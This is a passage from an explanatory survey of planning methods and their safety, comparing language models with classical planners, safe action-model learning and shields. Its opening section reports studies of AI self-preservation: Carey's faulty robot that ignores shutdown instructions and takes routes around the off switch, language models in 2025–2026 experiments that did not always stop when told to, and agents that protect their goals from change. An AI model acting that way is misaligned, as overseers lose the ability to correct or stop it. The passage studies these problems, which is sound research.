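The main objection is that the robot defers only if its beliefs about what people want are roughly right, but people most need an off switch when something in the robot is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the person knows which value the risky action has. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or +54. Both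 exceed 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In 5% of all cases it loses 50, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the robot can gain when it works properly.

Letting the person issue a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot also calculates that obeying it would be worse than carrying on. The robot is still uncertain about what the person wants, but none of the possibilities it considers is correct.

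Carey then hard-codes the robot to stop when told to. The person can now recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which yields a value of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. But if there is a route around the place where the button works, the faulty robot takes it, as the planner would take the second corridor. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even a robot without the fault shut down, so it does no useful work. If the reward only matches what the robot expects from carrying on, it may still avoid the button for a trivial gain, such as reusing the button's parts. Carey argues for systems whose obedience depends on one small, verified module, which is easier to get right than a complete account of what people might want.

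Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn U another way, it might disable the switch, find out U and then decide for itself. In the example above, that would be worth 6, compared with 5.1 for deferring to a person who is wrong a tenth of the time. The robot therefore has an incentive to defer only while the person knows something useful that it can't learn elsewhere.

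A PDDL goal is fixed by construction, but it is harder to tell whether a trained agent treats its goal as fixed. Paul Christiano argues that an agent disposed to accept correction will tend to repair flaws in that disposition. Joe Carlsmith has examined the worry that training may instead produce agents that protect their goals from change. *The Veto Variable* (2026) compares the two views and finds no result that decides between them. Following experiments on shutdown resistance in 2025, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven language models usually stopped when told to, but none did so every time, and the rate varied with the model and the task.

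## Language models against classical planners: valid plans and safe plans

Language models can read the same PDDL text as a classical planner. The planner searches for a plan, while the language model writes one using what it learned in training. The best language models now find working plans about as often as the best planners, but they are much less reliable at detecting that a working plan would hurt someone.

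### Checking a plan

VAL, the standard tool for checking plans, takes a PDDL description and a proposed plan and simulates the plan one action at a time. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a similar checker that parses each action, tests whether its preconditions hold in the current state, and tests whether the goal holds at the end. If a language model proposes that the delivery robot move straight from A to C, the checker rejects the plan at its first action, because no link runs from A to C.

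Checking a plan is far easier than finding one. A plan of 100 actions takes about 100 such steps to check, however many states a planner would have to search to find it. But the checker tests the plan only against what the description contains. VAL would pass the route through V because the original PDDL text doesn't mention the vase.

### The early verdict that language models can't plan

In the early 2020s, many claims that language models could plan were based on everyday tasks, where a model may just recall a familiar procedure. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) proposed a stricter test, in which a program generates problems of the kind used in planning competitions and checks the answers. The test covers eight skills, such as producing a plan, judging someone else's plan and replanning after an unexpected change.

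Its best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In one example, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. Its six-step plan worked, but four steps would have been enough, because the plan didn't need to start by lifting the red block off another block.

PlanBench also includes versions in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of actions and objects. The logic is unchanged, so a classical planner does equally well on them. If a language model does worse, it was probably relying on what the words mean.

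Two years later, most models still failed this test. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of them, but every ordinary model solved less than 5% when the same problems used misleading names. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% with the normal names, 52.8% with misleading ones and 37.3% with random strings. It solved only 23.6% of larger problems, which needed at least 20 steps, even with the normal names.

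The researchers also gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 as impossible, produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54, and returned an empty plan for the other 19. When the names were random strings, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost. The language model o1 took 40 seconds or more per problem and cost about $42 per 100 problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati concluded that earlier language models retrieved something resembling a plan. They thought o1 did something closer to reasoning, but with no guarantee of correct answers.

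### Letting the model propose and a checker decide

Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues still saw a use for language models in planning. In their LLM-Modulo design, a language model proposes a plan and a sound checker tests it. If the plan fails, the model tries again. The system outputs only plans that pass, so it is sound even though the language model isn't. Valmeekam and colleagues report that this approach had already solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in Logistics, a parcel-delivery domain.

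The loop isn't complete, however, because the model may never propose a plan that works. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, tried a similar loop, called SafePilot, with two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model. The original solved 25% of problems on average, and none in two of the four domains. The version they had trained on planning problems solved 97.5%, usually at the first attempt. It solved 95.5% even without the loop, so most of the improvement came from better proposals.

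In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a Python program to solve problems throughout a domain. The method guarantees, without an external checker, that the program's plans are valid for the PDDL description. These programs solved more problems than the planners in the comparison under fixed time and memory limits. The language models sometimes did better when meaningless symbols replaced the names in the PDDL description, which is hard to explain if they only recall familiar solutions.

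### Frontier models catch up

In 2025, language models still seemed less reliable than classical planners at solving planning problems. Goebel and Zips (2025) compared nine language models with the classical planner Fast Downward on 93 problems in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* The two best models each solved 63.4% of the problems, while Fast Downward solved all but two.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp got very different results with newer models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026). They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so no model could have seen the solutions. Many of the tasks were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and plans of more than 1,000 steps in some domains.

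Each language model received the PDDL text, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory. VAL checked every plan from the language models, and any valid plan counted, however long.

The strongest planner overall was Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's track for finding any valid plan. The last two columns give the results after random strings replaced all the names, which makes no difference to the planner:

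| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini, scrambled names | GPT-5, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 21 | 31 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 38 | 40 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 10 | 18 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 10 |
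| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 27 | 34 | 21 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 | 205 | 231 | 152 |

Results differed widely between domains. The planner solved almost twice as many Rovers tasks as Gemini and was clearly ahead in Miconic and Sokoban. Gemini's overall lead came mainly from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. A language model that has worked out the pattern can keep repeating it, while a planner searches through combinations of actions.

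Gemini's lead over the planners is also less firm than it looks from the totals. Two other planners in the study, LAMA and DecStar, each did better than Scorpion Maidu in some domains. With the best of the three planners picked in hindsight for each domain, the planners solve 253 tasks, compared with 247 for the language models when the best one is picked the same way. Language models and planners now seem about equally good on these tasks overall, though they do well on different ones.

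#### Did Gemini recognise the problems?

The tasks were new, which ruled out memorised solutions, but the domains are old and well known. Gemini's readable reasoning showed that it often recognised a domain even with its names scrambled. For example, it could identify Sokoban from the structure of a grid with things to push. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four.

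A model that has recognised a domain can use strategies it learned in training. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, a well-known method that always works but can waste moves.

Recognition can't explain most of Gemini's success, though. With the names scrambled, it solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised and seven fewer in the four it didn't. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, so it seems to have depended more on the names.

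#### What the comparison leaves out

The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds. The language models need large clusters of specialised chips. DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model in the study, requires more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, over 100 times the memory each planner had. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners.

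Katz, Kokel and colleagues say in *Position* that a rigorous comparison of this kind needs, among other things, new problems, an independent, sound checker, strong planners as opponents and equal resources. The study meets all of these conditions except equal resources. It is hard to say how much equal resources would have helped the planners, because the number of states to search can grow exponentially with the size of a task.

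Language models are also neither sound nor complete, so they can return invalid plans and miss valid ones. VAL rejects the invalid plans, but nothing makes up for the missed ones. When a complete planner finishes its search without finding a plan that takes a robot into a dangerous state, it establishes that the robot can't reach that state. A language model's failure to find such a plan doesn't establish this. Planners also still have a decisive advantage when people need the shortest plan instead of any valid one.

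#### Newer models

Later results are similar but less systematic. In a test by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in Blocksworld and all 48 in Grippers, a domain about robots carrying objects between rooms. Fast Downward solved 13 in Blocksworld and 7 in Grippers within five minutes per problem, and OPTIC, another planner, solved 22 and 31. The researchers deliberately chose problems complex enough to strain the planners, so these results show where planners fail but are weak evidence of how they perform on typical problems.

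The choice of model matters more than the prompting method, according to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026). Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an explicit plan raised success by up to 20 percentage points for three of the four models tested, but didn't help the fourth. These comparisons use models older than GPT-6 Astra, so they may well understate what the newest models can do.

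### A model that learned ten domains and no others

Classical planners can handle unfamiliar domains, but whether a language model can depends heavily on the model and its training. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on 40,000 problems from ten domains, each problem paired with a planner's solution. On new problems from those domains, 82.9% of its plans were valid, but it solved none of 500 problems from two domains that were not in its training examples.

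In the unfamiliar domains, the model mostly wrote correct PDDL and seldom broke a precondition, but its plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. It could apparently identify from the text which actions were possible, but not which ones would help.

Small changes to the text also lower the model's success rate. When the researchers replaced the names with new arbitrary symbols in each problem, in both training and testing, average success fell to 71.4%. In one domain it fell from 98% to zero. Removing the time stamps and brackets from the plans, which doesn't change their meaning, cut success in Blocksworld from 90% to 4%.

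They then tried reinforcement learning with VAL as the source of reward:

| VAL's verdict on the plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid and reaches the goal | 1 |
| Can be carried out but misses the goal | 0.1 |
| Breaks a precondition | −0.1 |
| Can't be read, or fails in some other way | 0 |

This restored success in Blocksworld to 92% without restoring the brackets, and average success reached 78.1%. Success in the unfamiliar domains stayed at zero. VAL can verify that a plan reaches its goal, but a reward based on its checks in ten domains doesn't determine what the model will do in an eleventh. The same problem arose in CoinRun, where the reward was correct but training had too little variety.

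The reward gives an unreadable plan a higher score than a sensible attempt that breaks one precondition, so a model could score higher by writing nonsense when it was likely to fail. There is no sign that this happened, perhaps because the model had learned to write readable plans before this stage. Fan and colleagues avoided the problem in their own training by giving unreadable plans the lowest reward.

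Belcamino and colleagues caution that they tested one small model on only two unfamiliar domains. Gemini's results with scrambled names suggest that larger models, trained on far more varied material, have this weakness to a much lesser degree. Still, a high success rate in familiar domains is poor evidence of how a model will perform in unfamiliar ones.

### Plans that work and do harm

Suppose someone tells a household robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. The robot can leave the knife on the table or put it in a drawer and close the drawer. Both plans achieve the goal, and VAL would accept either.

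Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a test of such choices, called DESPITE, in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. Its 12,279 tasks come from household-robot benchmarks, hospital records of injuries and a database of social norms. Some involve physical dangers, such as burns and collisions, and others involve breaches of privacy or etiquette. In one task, a delivery robot has to wait for a church service to finish instead of interrupting it.

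Each task has a hidden part. A simplified version of one action in the knife task could look like this:

```
(:action put-knife-on
  :parameters (?surface)
  :precondition (and (holding-knife) (robot-at ?surface))
  :effect (and (knife-on ?surface) (not (holding-knife))
               (when (child-near ?surface)
                     (increase (danger) 1))))
```

The last two lines add 1 to a danger counter if the robot leaves the knife where a child can reach it. The language model receives the action without these lines, but it also receives the fact that a child is near the table, so it has the information it needs to infer the danger. A checker then runs the model's plan with the hidden lines restored. The plan is safe only if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero, so the verdict doesn't depend on the opinion of a person or another model.

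#### Measuring planning and caution separately

A model that can't plan never produces a safe working plan, however cautious it is. Zhang and colleagues therefore use separate measures:

- **Feasibility (F)** is the share of tasks for which the plan reaches the goal, whether or not it does harm.
- **Safety (S)** is the share for which the plan reaches the goal without triggering any danger.
- **Safety intention (SI)** is the share for which the plan triggers no danger, even if it doesn't work.

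To calculate safety intention, the checker changes the state before each action so that the action's preconditions hold, then applies all of the action's effects. Suppose a plan puts the knife in the drawer without first opening it. The plan is infeasible, but the checker opens the drawer, finds that the knife ends up out of the child's reach, and counts the plan as showing safety intention.

This measure could make weak models look more cautious than they are. The checker skips any action that doesn't exist in the domain, so a plan made of invented actions triggers no danger and counts as cautious. The researchers report that across 110,001 results, the measure always matched the real outcome when a plan worked, but this was almost guaranteed because a working plan needs no repairs. Better evidence is that they read 50 plans themselves and agreed with the measure every time.

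#### Results

The main results come from 1,044 of the tasks, which the researchers selected because seven language models had found them difficult. The failure rates would presumably be lower on the full set. These are the five models that produced working plans for more than 90% of the difficult tasks:

| Model | Tasks with a working plan | Share of working plans that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% |
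| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best planner of the 23 models, failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous one for 28.3%. The body of the paper gives 28.7%, which seems to include the 0.4% with no working plan. GPT-5's working plans were the safest, but nearly one in five was still dangerous.

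Model size improves planning much more than caution. Among 18 openly available models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in feasibility but only 4.5 in safety intention. If the measure overstates the caution of weak models, caution may grow somewhat faster with size than this, but the gap is large.

The researchers found that a model's safety score is close to the product of the other two:

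S ≈ F × SI.

For GPT-5, the formula gives 0.995 × 0.814 = 0.81, which matches its actual score. According to this formula, the larger open models earn better safety scores mainly because more of their plans work. But producing more working plans also gives them more opportunities to do harm. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters produced working but dangerous plans for 30.9% of tasks, while Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters did so for about 0.5%, because it almost never produced a working plan.

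GPT-5 and the two Gemini models scored 71–81% on safety intention, well above the rest. No open model exceeded 57%. Training probably accounts for the difference, but the companies publish too little about their methods for anyone to identify the cause. Longer reasoning raised DeepSeek's feasibility from 51% to 99% but its safety intention only from 46% to 57%, so it isn't enough by itself to match the top three.

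The models had particular trouble with social dangers, which no sensor detects, and with tasks where the safe plan needed extra actions. They also often overlooked harm to nearby objects and surroundings, a category that includes the delivery robot's vase. For 74.1% of the tasks with that kind of danger, at least one of seven models produced an unsafe plan, compared with 65.2% of the tasks that endangered people.

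Plans could be less safe in real settings, where some available actions are irrelevant to the task. When the researchers added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, average safety dropped by 18.6 percentage points. GPT-5-mini still produced working plans almost every time, but its safety score fell by 22.9 points, so testing only whether its plans worked would have missed the drop.

### What a fair comparison looks like

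A classical planner given the same text would have no basis for avoiding the dangers, so these results favour classical planners less than they may seem to. The planner would not use the fact that a child is near the table, just as the delivery robot's planner did not use the fact that the vase was intact. In a typical DESPITE task, the safe plan needs one more action than the dangerous one, so a planner looking for the shortest plan would usually choose the dangerous one. GPT-5, given the same text, avoids most of the dangers.

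The result changes once someone writes the dangers into the problem. A sound planner then returns only plans that avoid every danger on the list. Zhang and colleagues relied on this when they built DESPITE, since ordinary planning programs supplied a safe and an unsafe reference plan for each task. (They discarded tasks for which the programs couldn't find both, so a perfect score for those planners would partly reflect the selection.)

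Language models can follow written rules too, though not with certainty. Fan and colleagues wrote safety rules in PDDL3, an extension of PDDL that can state what must hold throughout a plan. For the delivery robot, such a rule could be:

```
(:constraints (always (not (at V))))
```

After training on such problems, the 14-billion-parameter model broke a safety rule in at most one of the 50 test problems (2%) in each of the four domains. This is encouraging, but with so few test problems it is far from a guarantee. Adding a checker after the model would stop plans that break a written rule, but would sometimes leave no plan to use.

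| | Dangers left out of the text | Dangers written as rules |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | Has no basis for avoiding them | Avoids every one in any plan it returns |
| Language model | Infers many of them, unreliably | Usually obeys, with no guarantee |
| Language model with a sound checker | The checker can't detect them | Releases only plans that obey, if it finds any |

Fan and colleagues show that a language model can learn to follow safety rules, but their experiment doesn't show that classical planners break rules they are given. In Blocksworld, a classical planner breaks a rule in a way that would make two blocks collide, while the trained model obeys it. However, that planner used an older version of PDDL and apparently never received the rule. The model had learned from safe plans produced by OPTIC, itself a classical planner, which had been given the rules.

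A language model could suggest dangers, and a planner could then rule out plans that lead to them. A language model wrote the danger conditions for the tasks in DESPITE, so the human review of those tasks gives a rough indication of how much supervision this approach would need. Reviewers rejected 32.6% of the 18,219 tasks that had passed automatic checks, for reasons such as faulty logic, an implausible setting or an incomplete account of the danger. They rejected 55.1% of the tasks based on social norms, where it is often debatable whether a rule for people should apply to a robot.

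## Safe action-model learning: writing the planner's model from observed runs

In most of the cases so far, people wrote the planner's action model, which takes time and skill. A program can also learn an action model from records of what worked in the past. If it learns cautiously enough, every plan made with the learned model will work, although the planner will miss some other plans that would also work.

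### Planning without a given model

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, call this task safe model-free planning. The planner receives a starting state, a goal and a set of runs. Each run records a plan that someone carried out successfully in the same world, with every action and the full state before and after it. The planner isn't given the actions' preconditions or effects. It has to return a plan that is certain to reach the goal, and it can't experiment first, which rules out ordinary reinforcement learning. Stern and Juba give the example of tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient, where a failed plan would have serious consequences and the robots might be unable to compute another.

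The runs narrow down what each action can require and do. If a fact was false on one occasion when the action worked, it can't be a precondition. If it was true every time, it may be a precondition or a coincidence. If it was false before the action and true afterwards, it must be an effect. In symbols, for an action a that the runs show leading from states s to states s′,

pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s and ⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′.

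Stern and Juba take the largest possible set of preconditions and the smallest possible set of effects. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, extend the method to actions with blanks, such as "move from ?from to ?to". Their algorithm, SAM (Safe Action Model learning), works as follows:

1. For each action in the runs, list every possible fact and its negation as preconditions, and list no effects.
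2. Each time the action occurs in a run, delete any precondition that did not hold just before it.
3. Add as an effect anything that became true, or became false, when the action happened.

### A door and a power cut

Suppose the runs show a robot opening a door twice:

| Fact | Before the first opening | Before the second opening | After each opening | What SAM learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is at the door | True | True | Unchanged | Precondition |
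| Robot holds the key | True | True | Unchanged | Precondition |
| Power is on | True | True | Unchanged | Precondition |
| Light is on | True | False | Unchanged | Irrelevant |
| Door is open | False | False | True | Must be false before, true after |

The learned action is

```
(:action open-door
  :precondition (and (at-door) (has-key) (power-on)
                     (not (door-open)))
  :effect (door-open))
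```

The planner will not use this action during a power cut, even if the key is all the robot needs. If a person opens the door with the key during a power cut and SAM receives the record, SAM deletes the power condition, and the planner can then use the action without power. If the lock is electric, no such record will ever exist, so SAM correctly keeps the condition.

### Why the plans work and why some are missing

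All the real preconditions held every time the action worked, so they are all on SAM's list. Any action the learned model allows is therefore possible in reality.

The learned effects could still be incomplete, but this does no harm. Suppose that opening the door also switches the power on. The power was already on both times, so the runs show no change and SAM doesn't learn this effect. But the learned action requires the power to be on already, so the model still predicts the correct state after the door opens. The same is true of any other effect that never appears as a change in the runs. A plan that reaches the goal in the model therefore also reaches it in the world.

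To keep this guarantee, the learner gives up completeness. With no runs, the learned model contains no actions, and with few runs it contains many unnecessary preconditions. Juba and colleagues prove that no model learned from the same runs could allow more without risking a plan that fails. MuZero's learned model, by contrast, also makes predictions about unusual actions, and those predictions are often wrong.

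"Safe" here means only that the plan will not fail. The learned action model still reflects the habits, good or bad, of whoever produced the runs. Suppose the delivery robot's state description marks V as fragile, and every recorded trip took the long route. SAM will learn that the robot can enter a cell only if the cell isn't fragile, so the planner will avoid the vase even though no one wrote a rule against entering V. But a single recorded trip through V would remove that precondition, and the planner would go back to the short route.

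### How many runs are enough

The 2017 method learns about each specific action separately. A run in which a truck drives from A to B gives it no information about driving from B to C, and a model learned with eight blocks can't be used for nine. SAM pools the evidence from all moves, so the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on the number of trucks, blocks or places.

Let K be the number of ways to fit the domain's types of fact to the blanks in its actions. Juba and colleagues show that SAM needs at most

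m = (2K ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model will then leave no more than a share ε of solvable problems unsolved. This assumes that the new problems come from the same source as the ones in the runs.

The proof bounds the probability that SAM returns a bad model, meaning one that would rule out more than a share ε of runs like those observed. SAM can return a particular bad model only if none of the m runs contradicted it, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, or less than e^(−εm). For each of the K fits, the preconditions can require the fact, forbid it or ignore it, and the effects also have three options, so there are 3^(2K) possible models. With m runs, the probabilities for all the bad models add up to at most δ.

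In the paper's example, a truck can move, load a package or unload it. Juba and colleagues calculate that 324 runs are enough for ε = δ = 5% when K = 6. They seem to have left out facts about the package's location, and including these raises K to 8 and the number of runs to 412. Stern and Juba's earlier bound gives about 7,300 runs for a similar example with three locations and 149,000 with ten.

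In practice, far fewer runs may be enough. Juba and colleagues tested SAM on 12 domains from planning competitions. In 11 of them, SAM recovered the exact action model from a single run, and in the other it needed two. However, the researchers knew the true models and stopped when SAM's model matched, which someone who needs SAM because no model exists can't do. The guarantee that plans work still holds when there are too few runs or the new problems are unfamiliar, but the planner finds fewer plans.

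### What the guarantee assumes

SAM assumes that each action always has the same effects and that the runs record every relevant fact without error. A single error can break the guarantee. For example, if the power sensor wrongly reads "off" during one door opening, SAM deletes the power condition and never restores it, so the robot may later try to open an electric lock during a power cut.

Juba and colleagues believe SAM could be extended to handle random sensor errors if their rates are known or equal for all facts, but plans would then be safe only with high probability. If the rates are unknown and differ between facts, and the world is also partly random, learning a safe model seems impossible. They consider their assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors.

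Like any learner, SAM also misses conditions that no sensor measures. If damp makes the door jam, for example, a plan can still fail.

### A learned model against trained policies in Minecraft

*Integrating Reinforcement Learning, Action Model Learning, and Numeric Planning* (Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, 2025) compares planning with a learned model to learning a policy from the same runs, on two Minecraft tasks. The tasks are crafting a wooden sword and a wooden pogo stick. The pogo stick is harder because it needs more materials, and an agent that turns all its planks into sticks may be unable to finish.

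These tasks involve quantities, so the researchers used NSAM, a version of SAM that handles numbers. The learned preconditions allow an action only when the quantities are within the range that the runs cover. If the agent made planks with between one and eight logs in its inventory during the runs, the learned action is unavailable with nine. To learn effects, NSAM solves linear equations that relate the quantities before and after each action. It could find, for example, that making planks uses one log and yields four planks. A standard planner, Metric-FF, then plans with the learned model.

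For each of three map sizes, there were 1,000 pogo problems and 200 sword problems, and the researchers used four-fifths of them for training. The alternatives were:

- behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's action in each state;
- GAIL, which trains a policy to imitate the expert so well that a second network can't tell them apart;
- DQN and a variant, QR-DQN, trained on the recorded runs with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

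GAIL, DQN and QR-DQN never solved either task, despite extensive tuning. The success rates for the pogo stick with the other two methods were:

| Map size | Cloning, 5-step problems | Learned model, 5-step problems | Cloning, 12 steps or more | Learned model, 12 steps or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 99% | 96% | 78% | 95% |
| 10 × 10 | 77% | 97% | 34% | 96% |
| 15 × 15 | 71% | 98% | 13% | 91% |

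With only 40 runs, cloning solved over 80% of sword problems, the easier task, on every map size. The learned model could not yet do that, but it had caught up by 100 runs. On larger maps, a model learned on the smallest maps worked almost as well as one learned on the larger maps themselves, because an action's preconditions are the same on any map.

The experiment suited planning in several ways. The agents received exact facts instead of images and could teleport to any cell, so they didn't have to find routes. Metric-FF produced the expert runs using a hand-written model, so the study doesn't show how well NSAM would learn from human players. On the largest maps, the planner had up to an hour per pogo problem. Still, the gap on long problems is too large to dismiss, and all the methods learned from the same runs.

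#### Combining the two

NSAM can't collect its own runs, because a planner that uses only proven actions never tries anything new. Reinforcement learning explores but wastes many steps. Benyamin and colleagues combined them in a system called RAMP:

1. At the start of an episode, the planner looks for a plan with the model learned so far. If it finds one, the agent carries it out.
2. If not, a policy trained by PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, chooses the actions.
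3. When the policy reaches the goal, NSAM updates the model from the new run. The planner then tries the same problem again, and if it fails, RAMP looks for shortcuts in the run.
4. The policy trains on the resulting plan or shortened run.

After 50 pogo problems on the largest map, RAMP had solved 84%, compared with 68% for PPO alone. On the smallest map, RAMP had solved 100% and PPO 92%. In some cases, RAMP's plans were about a hundred times shorter than PPO's.

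The researchers also tested RAMP with parts removed. On the largest map, a version that used the learned model only to find shortcuts, without the planner, still solved 82% of pogo problems. A version that only cut loops out of the runs, with no learned model, solved 56%, fewer than PPO alone. So most of the gain on that map came from the action model, and the planner contributed little.

### Language models that write PDDL

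Learning from runs is impossible if nobody has done the task before. A language model can instead write PDDL from a description in ordinary language, and a classical planner can then use the PDDL to search for a plan. How well this works depends on how often the language model gets the PDDL right.

#### How often the models are correct

*ALPSBench*, by Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues, tested nine language models on 24 planning domains with the actions removed. The models had to rewrite the actions from descriptions of varying detail. The domains were new, so no model could have memorised them. In one set-up, which allowed up to three rounds of corrections from a syntax checker, the checker accepted 94% of the easy domains, 89% of the medium ones and 71% of the hard ones.

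Far fewer were correct. For the easy and medium domains, the researchers made plans with the language model's version of each domain and with the true one, then tested each set of plans in the other version. GPT-5-mini did best, with all the plans working in both directions for five of the 16 domains. In the hard domains, the most common mismatch was a model that accepted plans because it was too permissive about when actions are possible.

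Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu's *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* found a similar pattern in about 100 existing domains. When language models wrote a whole domain at once, the syntax checker accepted 32% at the first attempt and 87% after up to three corrections. Writing one action at a time raised these figures to 65% and 93%. Even after corrections, the actions' preconditions matched the true ones less well (an average F1 score of 64%) than their effects did (70%), probably because people describing an action usually mention what it does but leave out what it requires.

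SAM includes unnecessary conditions, which make the planner miss valid plans, whereas a language model tends to leave out necessary ones, so the planner returns plans that fail. The language models in these two studies are not among the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

#### How people and programs can find the errors

A syntax checker catches a missing bracket or an argument of the wrong type, but not a missing precondition. Successful runs don't expose one either, because, as Juba and colleagues point out, a model with correct effects and no preconditions is consistent with every successful run. To find a missing precondition, someone has to see an action fail or know the task well enough to notice the omission.

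ALPSBench also tested whether language models could detect such gaps. The researchers inserted errors into some of the actions and asked 360 questions about them. Without worked examples, the models could name a wrongly added fact 55% of the time but a missing one 45% of the time. When the question didn't hint at the type of error, they gave a fully correct diagnosis in 58% of cases, and the best model did so in 75%. In yes-or-no questions, 17.5% of all answers reported an error that wasn't there, while 4.6% missed a real one.

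Each of these domains has only three to ten actions, so a person can read it in full. Reading is a good way to find a condition that shouldn't be there. For example, a reader of the door action can ask whether the door really needs power. A missing condition is harder to spot because there is no line to question. The studies tested language models, not engineers, so they don't show how often people would notice a missing one.

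SAM could help here if some runs exist. Every real precondition is on SAM's list, so a condition that a language model writes but SAM has deleted must be wrong. A person should check the conditions that are on SAM's list but missing from the language model's version. For the door, the language model might leave out the power, and the person would then check whether the door needs it. The list could be long after only a few runs, but it would shrink with each new one.

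#### Leaving the action model to people

In Saraiva and Kirste's *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, people supply the action model, and the language model adds only the objects, starting facts and goal, usually a few at a time. Planning software checks each addition and rejects invalid ones, such as a fact about an object that doesn't exist. The language model can then correct that item without rewriting the rest.

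Two openly available language models wrote 98–100% of 2,550 problems in Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers exactly right, and 99–100% of the plans were valid. The domains are well known and the descriptions followed templates, so a vague request from a real user would be harder. The software can't detect a goal that is well formed but isn't what the user meant. The results still suggest that stating a problem is much easier for language models than working out the rules of an unfamiliar world.

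### Repairing one precondition or retraining a policy

Suppose the robot won't open the door in a power cut, and its owners know that the key is enough. With a learned action model, they can delete `(power-on)` from one line. Later plans for any goal can then use the door in a power cut, and all other actions in the model stay the same.

Deleting the precondition by hand loses SAM's guarantee, because the plans then depend on the owners being right about the lock. If they instead record one successful opening during a power cut, SAM deletes the precondition itself and the guarantee still holds. Adding a precondition is less risky. It can leave the planner without a plan, but it can't make an action fail that would otherwise have worked.

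If the robot instead had a policy cloned from the same two openings, the owners would have no line to delete. They would have to collect demonstrations of opening doors without power and retrain the network. Retraining can also change the network's behaviour in other situations, so they would need to retest those. They also could not be sure that it had learned the general rule. After KataGo's developer trained it against one ring attack, it was still vulnerable to others. In the Minecraft study, the researchers trained a separate cloned policy for each map size, with up to 800 pogo runs for each, while the learned action model transferred to larger maps without retraining.

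Editing a line of the model is quick only once someone knows which line is wrong, and the edit may still need testing, as every change to Remote Agent's model did. SAM also can't learn from images and other raw inputs until a person or another program has turned them into facts, whereas a policy can use them directly.

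## Shields and guaranteed-safe designs: a checked model around a trained agent

A trained policy contains no written rules that people can edit, but they can run it inside a program that does. The policy still chooses the actions, and the program blocks any that could break a rule. KataGo's ban on early passing was a program of this kind with a single rule. More general designs use a model of the environment to work out which actions to block, so their protection depends on the model's accuracy.

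### A shield for a water tank

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a program called a shield to keep an agent from breaking a safety rule. People write the rule and a rough model of how the environment can behave. A solver then finds the states from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does within that model, and the shield blocks every action that might lead out of those states.

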